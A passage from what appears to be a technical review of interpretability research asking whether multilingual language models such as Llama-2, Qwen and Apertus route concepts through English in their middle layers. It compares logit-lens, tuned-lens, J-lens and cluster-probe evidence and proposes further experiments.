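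Zhong and colleagues describe the models as selecting the latent language most similar to the source or target, but a model could produce the same readout without selecting a language. If the output vectors of Japanese 準備 and simplified Chinese 准备 lie close together, a hidden state that moves towards the Chinese word will also raise the score of the Japanese one. The Japanese word may then appear first simply because the model was trained on much more Japanese. 準備 is also the traditional Chinese spelling, so the spelling alone doesn't show which language the word belongs to.

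The experiment also can't separate the effect of similarity between two languages from the effect of shared spelling, because French and English share a script and much vocabulary, and Japanese and Chinese share many characters. Korean would be a useful addition, since its grammar resembles that of Japanese but it has its own script.

These results are a problem for any version of the account in which concepts always lie closest to one dominant language. They fit better with the narrower claim that Llama-2 favours English because English was the only language present in very large amounts in its training data.

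The training text also changed which country's answers the models favoured. Zhong and colleagues wrote 49 questions about "our country", such as what its official language is. When they asked in Japanese, Llama-2 favoured the American answers through most of the middle layers, and its final answer for the official language was 英語 ("English"). Swallow and LLM-jp-3 showed 日本語 ("Japanese") in much earlier layers. When the questions were in English, all three models favoured the American answers. The experiment resembles the breakfast test suggested earlier, but it doesn't show that the language of the middle layers *causes* the cultural default. In most Japanese text, "our country" presumably means Japan, so Swallow could have learned the association directly.

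### Models from Chinese developers

Models developed in China aren't necessarily trained on more Chinese than English, so they may not be a good test of the prediction. Tamo and colleagues found a bias towards English in Qwen-3-32B that lasted through the middle layers, but found none in BLOOM. Their prompts were in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so they didn't test Qwen on Chinese.

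*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compared the hidden states of R1-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, across languages. The hidden states for languages with plenty of training data were the most similar to those for English, which the paper takes as a sign of convergence towards an English-centred pathway. But every comparison was with English, so the similarities would look much the same if these languages converged on a neutral point, or even on Chinese.

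Some evidence suggests that Qwen favours both English and Chinese. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to three models on science, maths and programming tasks. Many Chinese tokens appeared in Qwen-3 and in a Swallow model, while a third model, CAT-Thinking, showed mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers. The researchers inspected the tokens by hand because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters for an automatic count to tell them apart. The paper's curves therefore separate only English from everything else. On English science questions, Qwen-3 moved to English earlier than the other two models.

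The results for Qwen3-VL agree with this. When the questions were in French or German, the concept heads decoded mostly as English and otherwise as Chinese. Similarity between the languages may again play a part, since French and German are closer to English than to Chinese.

### Changing the mixture and nothing else

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* varies the mix of languages in the training data across five versions of a 12-layer model, all with the same architecture and tokenizer. In four versions, English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, and the rest was divided equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The fifth version was trained without English.

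Each feature's score is the entropy of its activity across the five languages, scaled so that 0 means the feature responds to only one language and 1 means it responds equally to all five. The scores were highest in the middle layers in every version, including the one without English, where they peaked at layers 5 and 6.

These scores show that the languages share features, but not which language those features favour. To examine English more directly, the paper measures what share of the features specific to each other language are also specific to English. This overlap rose from about 77% in the model trained on 20% English to 84% in the model trained on 90%, and the paper concludes that English acts as a "convergence point".

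The figures give little support to that conclusion. In the balanced model, the other languages overlapped more with one another (89% on average) than with English, so English was the outlier. In the model with 90% English, English's overlaps of 83–84% were unremarkable, falling between those of French with German (78.1%) and Chinese with Arabic (86.6%).

The definition of a language-specific feature is also flawed. It requires at least half of the sequences that activate the feature to be in that language. Apart from exact ties, no feature can meet this condition for two languages, so the overlap should be close to zero. The researchers presumably computed something else, perhaps how many features are often active in both languages.

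Even the most English-heavy of these mixtures had only 36 times as much English as Chinese, whereas Llama-2's training data had almost 700 times as much. The models trained on these mixtures are also far smaller than Llama-2, with about 178 million parameters.

Raising the English share of a fixed amount of text also reduces the amount of text in other languages. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated these two changes by training models on 30 languages in two ways. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, predictions in the other languages stayed about as good up to roughly 40% English and then got worse. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English, predictions in those languages were largely unaffected even at 60% English. *Double Trouble* similarly compares small bilingual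 models with English-only models matched either on the amount of English or on total training.

Foroutan and colleagues measured prediction and benchmark scores, not hidden states, so their results don't show which language the middle layers favoured. The results do suggest that if extra English in the training data biases the concept space towards English, the bias does little harm as long as the data still includes enough of the other languages.

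They also trained models in which Russian replaced English as the largest language. They call this the "pivot" language, meaning a well-represented language that helps the model learn others, not a step in the model's processing. When the pivot language made up no more than half of the training text, English and Russian helped the smaller languages about equally. At higher shares, Russian was slightly better, and a mixture of the two gave the best results overall.

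A researcher could test the account directly by having these models translate between Kazakh and Uzbek, two of the smaller languages, neither of which is related to Russian or English. The test would be whether the lens shows Russian words in the Russian-heavy model and English words in the English-heavy one. The models may be too small to translate well, and Russian would have the advantage of a shared script, but the experimenter would control how much of each language the models were trained on.

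### Tokenizers, translated text, size and instruction tuning

von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, isolated the tokenizer. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters each, on one language or on equal amounts of English and another language. The vocabulary always had 64,000 tokens, but they built it from text in 419, 20, five or two languages. The fewer languages the vocabulary had to cover, the earlier the model's representations of translated sentences matched.

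The first layer at which at least 90% of English and German sentences were closer to their own translation than to any other sentence was layer 13 with the 419-language vocabulary and layer 10 with the two-language one. The models with better tokenizers also saw more text, because more of it fit into the same number of tokens. That probably doesn't fully explain their advantage, because the advantage appeared within the first 5 billion tokens and persisted to 30 billion.

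A poor tokenizer can therefore delay the point at which languages come together. This measure can't show whether a poor tokenizer also makes the model favour English, because it treats both languages in a pair alike. Balanced training data don't guarantee that a tokenizer will treat languages equally, since the one in the cross-layer transcoder study favoured English despite being trained on equal amounts of each language.

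Translated text could make English central even in a balanced mixture. If most of the translations in the training data have English on one side, a model might learn to connect Thai and Vietnamese mainly through English. In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) trained OLMo 2 further on ten Asian languages. One version learned from sentences paired with English translations, and the other from separate texts in each language. With one billion parameters, the version trained on sentence pairs scored 24.1 translating from English and 26.2 translating into English on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. The other version scored 12.5 and 14.5. These scores show that translated text helps a model connect each language with English, but they don't measure which language its middle layers favour.

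The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of translation data either, because every sentence pair includes English. Going by the published token counts, English made up about half of the further training data with sentence pairs and about a quarter without them. The EuroLLM checkpoints have a similar problem, because when the developers switched to translations between many languages, they also reduced the share of English and raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34.4%.

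The original experiment is still the best evidence on the effect of model size. Its three Llama-2 models had the same training mixture and tokenizer, and all of them showed English in the middle layers, even though the largest was ten times the size of the smallest. Size could still affect how strong the English phase is. Schut and colleagues suggested that it does, but the models they compared also differed in their training data.

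Measuring the effect of *instruction tuning*, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, requires comparing the same model before and after it. Bayazit and colleagues include instruction-tuned variants among their models, but the differences they found between Llama-2, Aya and Apertus could have several causes. The full training mixtures weren't available, so they ordered the models mainly by accuracy on multilingual questions. A newer model can score higher because of better data, longer training or a better tokenizer, and any of these might also explain why English was weaker in Apertus.

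## Whether the probes reveal the English bias or produce it

Most of the evidence for an English phase comes from the logit lens. Wendler and colleagues used it on Llama-2, and much of the later work on sentences, on Japanese and Chinese models, and on answers that disappear in the last layers used it too. If the lens is biased toward English, that bias affects all of these results.

### What the logit lens can miss and what it can distort

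Training adjusts the unembedding to turn *final* hidden states into scores for words. Shani and Basirat (2025), in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models*, object that middle-layer states need not use the same directions for the same words. They cite a finding by Belrose and colleagues that the lens's top token in BLOOM was often the input token. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) applies the lens only to the last ten layers, where fragments of romanized words were readable, and treats the result as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct causal evidence.

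This mismatch is more likely to make the readout miss information than show information that isn't there. A meaningless readout wouldn't repeatedly give "flower" for "fleur" and "mountain" for "montagne", so the state must contain something about the meaning when the right English word appears. The absence of the Chinese word is much weaker evidence about what the state contains, because the model may hold information about Chinese in a direction that the unembedding doesn't pick up. Token energy is low in the middle layers, which means a large part of the state could hold such information.

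A bias towards English could also come from the output vectors. In the earlier worked example, a state with no language component decoded as "flower" because the English word's vector had the larger concept component. The same may well be true of Llama-2's vectors, since it was trained on much more English than Chinese.

The number of tokens counted for each language also affects the result. *Language Defaults Before Content* adds up the probability of all the tokens in a script. When Gemma-3-4B translated from English into Norwegian Nynorsk, Latin-script tokens already had about half of the probability in the early layers, presumably because they make up a large part of the vocabulary. Any method that counts all English-looking tokens inflates the probability of English in a similar way. Wendler and colleagues' score avoids most of this problem because it counts only tokens that can begin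 the right word.

The Japanese and Chinese tokens reported in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* show that the lens doesn't favour English in every model. But each model has its own unembedding, so the difference could come from the middle states or from the output vectors.

The output vectors are part of the model, so I don't think a bias in them would make the English phase just an artifact. A model whose output vectors favour English words would tend to answer in English if its last layers added nothing. The lens would correctly show that tendency, and would mislead only if we used it to infer the language of the concept.

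### Whole words and word pieces

When the Llama-2 models copied words, the detour through English was weakest for Chinese, the only language besides English whose test words were all single tokens. Wendler and colleagues conclude that tokenization "forces latents through an English-biased semantic space".

Splitting words into tokens could also produce this pattern in the readout alone. Suppose a tokenizer splits the German "Blume" ("flower") into "Bl" and "ume", while the English "flower" is a single token. The output vector for "Bl" is shared by "Blut" ("blood"), "Blatt" ("leaf") and every other word that starts with that token, so it can't point strongly towards flowers. A language-neutral hidden state representing a flower would then score higher for "flower" than for "Bl", and the lens would show an English phase.

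An experiment on English words suggests that a readout of a split word's first piece often misses the word's meaning, even though that meaning is available to the model once it has read the whole word. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, found a direction in the hidden states for each of 500 words that were single tokens in five models. They then split each word in two, so that "airport" became "air" and "port", and checked which of the 500 directions it matched best. A vector based on the first piece matched the right word only 29% to 58% of the time, depending on the model. When they let the model read both pieces and took the vector from later positions, it matched at least 98% of the time.

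However, tokenization can't explain the whole English phase. In the translation and cloze tasks, English also came first when the answer was Chinese, even though both words in each pair were single tokens. The explanation also doesn't fit the results for copying Estonian, which resembled those for copying Chinese although nearly all Estonian words take several tokens.

The German results allow a more direct check, since 45 of the 104 German words are single tokens and 59 are not. If English led by much less for the single-token words, part of its lead in German would come from tokenization. This comparison wouldn't need new prompts. However, single-token words are probably also more common, which could make them easier for the model.

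### Correcting the lens

Wendler and colleagues rejected the tuned lens as a remedy because training it to match the final, non-English answer would "optimize away" an English phase.

The earlier sphere example shows how this could happen. The middle state was (0, 10, 17.4), with coordinates for language, concept and context, and the plain lens gave "flower" a score of 8 and 花 a score of 6. Suppose the context coordinate is positive when the answer should be in Chinese and negative when it should be in English. A correction that adds the context coordinate to the language coordinate would then bring the readout closer to the final answer for both kinds of prompt. The corrected state is (17.4, 10, 17.4), and the scores become:

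score("flower") = (−0.6 × 17.4) + (0.8 × 10) = −2.4

score(花) = (0.8 × 17.4) + (0.6 × 10) = 19.9

Switching from the plain lens to the tuned lens changes the readout from mostly English to almost entirely Chinese, although the model's hidden state is the same. The Chinese readout has some basis, since the state did contain the information that the answer should be in Chinese. The plain lens shows which word the state most resembles, while the tuned lens shows which word it will probably lead to. We can't tell from this difference alone which language, if any, the concept belongs to.

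A newer method corrects for changes between layers without fitting the answer to each prompt. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to a middle state would affect the final states at that position and all later ones, and averages these effects over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in a final state / change in the middle state)

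JLens(h) = LogitLens(Jh)

The average covers many contexts, so the J-lens captures which words a state generally makes the model more likely to output, now or later. This should make it less likely than the tuned lens to erase an English phase. But it could favour English if most of the 1,000 prompts were in English. A state for the concept of a flower would then lead, on average, to the word "flower", even if the model would use 花 just as readily in Chinese text.

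A researcher using the J-lens on this question would need to average over equal amounts of text in each language. The method still scores only single tokens, a limitation that Gong and colleagues set out to remove. Their version proposes whole phrases and scores each as a unit, so it could in principle compare "flower" with a German or Russian word that the tokenizer splits.

### Three probes on the same hidden states

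Bayazit and colleagues tested how much the choice of probe matters. They used the logit lens, the tuned lens and a cluster-based probe on up to 12 models and up to 27 languages. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The cluster probe is a Gaussian mixture model, which they took from Shani and Basirat. For each language, they recorded a model's hidden states on up to 100 sentences. They compressed the states at each layer, keeping 98% of the variation between them, and calculated the average position for each language and the spread around it in every direction. Each language then becomes a cloud of points with a centre and a width. The probe assigns a new state h to languages by comparing the clouds:

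P(language | h) = density of that language's cloud at h / (sum of the densities of all the clouds at h)

Suppose the clouds are one-dimensional, with English centred on 0 and Turkish on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A state at 1.5 is closer to the Turkish centre, and the formula gives a probability of 73% for Turkish and 27% for English. The probe doesn't use the vocabulary, so neither the unembedding nor the number of tokens per word affects this step directly.

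In the controlled tasks, Bayazit and colleagues knew the right word in every language, so they could add up token probabilities as before. Ordinary text has no single right continuation, so they had each lens generate short continuations from the middle layers and used a program called GlotLID to identify the language. They took all the measurements over five token positions in the middle of each prompt. The open-ended material included 882 exam questions from INCLUDE in ten non-English languages.

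They compared the results with several measures. As an example, suppose a probe gives a state from a Turkish question 50% English, 30% Turkish and 20% French:

- **Dominance** is the probability of the leading language, here 0.5.
- **Pivot rate** is the share of prompts on which the leading language isn't the language of the task. This prompt would count as a pivot to English.
- **Agreement** is how often two probes have the same leading language. If another probe gave this state 40% Turkish and 39% English, the two would disagree, although the second probe hardly distinguishes the languages.

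On the INCLUDE questions, the plain logit lens assigned English much more probability in the second half of the layers than either of the other probes did. It also assigned English more probability than it did in the controlled translation task, which counted only known translations of the right word. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that English words remain accessible when the method doesn't restrict the answers.

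Some of this English may be noise. The plain lens's continuations were reportedly hard to interpret for some models. GlotLID's labels were still limited to the candidate languages, with probabilities summing to 1, so a meaningless string of Latin letters could have counted as English.

The tuned lens moved probability towards the language of the task. Bayazit and colleagues take this as a sign that the lens may partly convert the middle-layer evidence into the final language, as Wendler and colleagues had feared. The tuned lenses were trained on ordinary text in 27 languages, in which a Turkish passage nearly always continues in Turkish, so training would push a lens to predict Turkish words whenever the context shows any sign of Turkish.

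### Results for Llama-2, Aya, Apertus and OLMo-2

The results of the cluster probe differed between models:

| Model | Accuracy on INCLUDE | Dominance from early to late layers | Pivots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7% | drops sharply near the start, then recovers | to English and to other languages |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.8% | high almost throughout | few confident ones, in a separate test |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1% | drops sharply near the start, then recovers | a marked but temporary rise in pivots to English |
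| Apertus-8B | 53.1% | low until a rise in the late layers | almost entirely to languages other than English |

When dominance falls, the probe can no longer clearly assign the states to one language. The fall and recovery in Llama-2 and Aya therefore resemble the three-stage account, with language-specific states at both ends and mixed ones in between. In these models the mixing began much earlier than in the lens-based estimates, which generally changed late in the network.

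In OLMo-2, unlike in the other models, the languages stayed apart in the cluster probe at almost every layer, yet the earlier patching experiments found concepts that work across languages there too. The two findings are compatible if a state holds both a shared concept and a marker of the text's language. The cluster probe would detect the marker, and patching would carry over the concept. High dominance in the cluster probe is therefore not evidence against shared concepts.

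For Apertus, both the plain lens and the cluster probe gave English little probability on average. But averages over several languages can hide a high probability for one of them, and in the cluster probe, one other language could still receive more probability than the language of the task. It would be strange if Apertus processed a Spanish question in Icelandic or Finnish, so many of these pivots probably reflect overlapping clouds.

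Changing the subject of the questions or the set of languages made much less difference than changing the model or the probe. The main exception was that with 21 candidate languages instead of nine, dominance was generally lower and pivot rates were higher, as one would expect when the same probability is split among more languages.

### Changes during training and instruction tuning

Bayazit and colleagues compared ten published versions of OLMo-2 and ten of Apertus, saved after between about 210 billion and 4 trillion tokens of training. They introduced a stricter measure, the *confident pivot*, which counts a pivot only if a language other than that of the text has at least 60% of the probability. The Turkish example above, with 50% English, would no longer count.

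In OLMo-2, dominance in the cluster probe was high from the first version onwards, while in the logit lens it settled over the first 20–30% of training. Confident pivots were rare in the cluster probe but moderately common in the logit lens, where they slowly increased. Bayazit and colleagues attribute this to training mainly on English. In their view, the languages separate early inside the model, while the route to the output stays biased towards English.

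Apertus changed more abruptly. With both probes, the transition came between roughly 20% and 40% of training, after which the leading language had about 90% of the probability in the late layers. But the two probes rarely had the same leading language, and they agreed less than in OLMo-2.

Bayazit and colleagues treat such disagreement as information about different aspects of processing, not as a sign that a probe has failed. That is reasonable for the middle layers but harder to accept for the late layers of Apertus. Halfway through an ordinary Spanish sentence, the text so far is Spanish and the next word almost certainly will be too, so a good probe of either the input or the output should give Spanish. If two probes give different languages with high confidence in these layers, at least one is probably wrong. Researchers could therefore use the late layers as a partial test of each probe,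 even though nobody can observe the right answer for the middle layers.

Instruction tuning had little effect, although Bayazit and colleagues had expected it to push the models towards English because instruction data is often less multilingual than the text used in the main training. The differences between the original and instruction-tuned versions of Apertus, Llama-3.1 and EuroLLM were modest, with no systematic shift towards English, and were much smaller than the changes during the main training. If the English signal reflects something in the models, it probably forms before instruction tuning.

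### How a cluster probe can hide a pivot

The cluster probe doesn't use the vocabulary, but its design makes a bias toward English harder to detect. Bayazit and colleagues fitted the clouds separately at each layer. If all Turkish text moved into the region of English text at layer 20, the Turkish cloud for that layer would move with it. If these were the only two languages and their clouds coincided exactly, the probe would score every Turkish state as 50% Turkish and 50% English.

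Any remaining trace of Turkish would break the tie in favour of Turkish, and the trace could be very small. Suppose the two clouds differ by only 0.2 standard deviations in each of 500 independent directions. In one direction, a state at the Turkish centre would get barely more than 50% for Turkish. Over all 500, the small differences multiply, and the odds become

e^(500 × 0.2² / 2) = e^10, or about 22,000 to 1

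in favour of Turkish. The model's later layers might use almost none of these differences, and the concept itself might be the same as for English. Bayazit and colleagues also treated the directions as independent, which can make the probe too confident if they aren't.

Because the method makes temporary pivots to English hard to find, the ones in Aya are more interesting than the low probability of English elsewhere. They might still come from a mismatch between the texts. The researchers fitted the clouds on sentences from news and Wikipedia and applied them to exam questions, which could fall outside the cloud of their own language for reasons other than a pivot.

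The same weakness affects the study that introduced the method. Shani and Basirat used the method to test whether models internally translate into a dominant language. They studied two 24-layer models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and BLOOM (1.7 billion), using 100 parallel sentences in each of nine languages. These included Czech and Icelandic, which neither model was trained on.

The clusters separated the languages well in the first and last layers and much less well between them, in layers 3–14 of mGPT and 5–18 of BLOOM. For each layer, Shani and Basirat then gave every language T a dominance score, which is not the same as dominance in the later study:

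dominance of T = average probability of T over the text in the other eight languages

In the middle layers, the scores were mostly around 0.1. Shani and Basirat take this to mean that each language dominates only about 10% of the other languages' tokens, and conclude that the signs of dominance are weak.

If the representations of all nine languages coincided, each language would score 1/9, or 0.11, so a score of 0.1 is close to what complete mixing would produce. The nine published scores for layer 7 of mGPT add up to 0.95, which implies that a token's own language received only about 16% of the probability on average. Such scores are good evidence that the languages overlap, but they can't show whether the languages all moved into a neutral region or into the region of English.

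The wrongly assigned tokens are more informative, because if the other languages lay around English, those tokens should often fall in the English cloud. But at most 4.8% of any other language's tokens were assigned to English in mGPT, and at most 2.6% in BLOOM. Many more were assigned to Hindi, up to 35% for some languages. Shani and Basirat suspect that Hindi's script, punctuation or tokenization may be responsible. A wide cloud can also attract unusual tokens from every language, so the number assigned to Hindi doesn't suggest that the models work in Hindi.

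They also looked at tokens for which another language was more than ten times as probable as the token's own. Most were punctuation marks or names. In English and French, the nouns were mainly related or borrowed words, such as "decade" (French "décennie") and "club", which share a form and so need no translation. Schut and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with the lens, where English appeared mostly for nouns and verbs. The studies used different models and tested the hidden state for different things, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

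Neither BLOOM nor mGPT was a strong test of the claim about Llama-2. English makes up only about 30% of BLOOM's training text, and an earlier study that used the logit lens also found no single dominant language in BLOOM. English and Russian were both prominent in mGPT's training data, but Russian wasn't among the nine languages tested. The later study therefore gives good reason to doubt that every multilingual model is centred on English, but little reason to think that the lens gave Wendler and colleagues a false result for Llama-2.

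### What remains without the logit lens

Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their comparison which probe is right, because there is no known answer to check against and they ran no interventions. The disagreement between the probes also doesn't show that the lens created the English signal, since a state can decode as English without lying close to English text.

Setting the lens aside would remove a lot of evidence. The English phase in Llama-2, the English words behind French and Dutch sentences, and the Japanese words in Japanese models all depend on it. Token energy would also have to be set aside, because it compares hidden states with the same output vectors. The original study would then lose its main argument that the English pivot is semantic rather than lexical.

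The evidence for shared concepts would still hold, because neither the patching experiments nor the shared features in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* depend on the lens.

Some evidence for an English default would also hold if the logit lens were biased toward English. Qwen3-VL and Qwen-2.5-7B both often switched to English when researchers removed their language signals, and a bias in the lens can't have changed what the models wrote. But these results concern the language a model falls back on, and are much weaker evidence that its concepts lie closer to English.

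*Language Defaults Before Content* makes a rare comparison between the lens and an intervention on the same prompts. Patching had switched Gemma-3-4B's output at layers 15 and 16 for English and at layer 24 for other languages, and the lens roughly matched these layers. For translation into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of Latin-script tokens rose from about 0.50 at layer 15 to 0.94 at layer 19. For translation into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23, then reached 0.38 at layer 24 and 0.97 at the end.

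The match in timing makes it unlikely that the lens was just producing noise in these layers, but it is weaker evidence of a bias toward English. Norwegian also uses the Latin script, and the prompts started from English, so some of the English function words that appeared in the middle layers could have come from the source text.

The steering results also don't depend on the lens. Schut and colleagues found that English vectors worked best, but that could be because they are less noisy estimates of the same concepts. No result obtained without the lens has yet shown directly that Llama-2's concepts lie closer to English.

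An intervention could test whether the model's answers depend on the English signal. A researcher could take Turkish prompts on which the lens shows an English word and the cluster probe gives Turkish, and find the direction that separates the output vector of the English word from that of its Turkish translation. Removing the English part along this direction would stop the lens from favouring English while preserving what the two words have in common. If the Turkish answers then got worse, and a change of the same size along a French direction did no harm, later layers would evidently be using something specific to English. If the answers stayed the same, they wouldn't depend on the English word, even though the lens can decode it.
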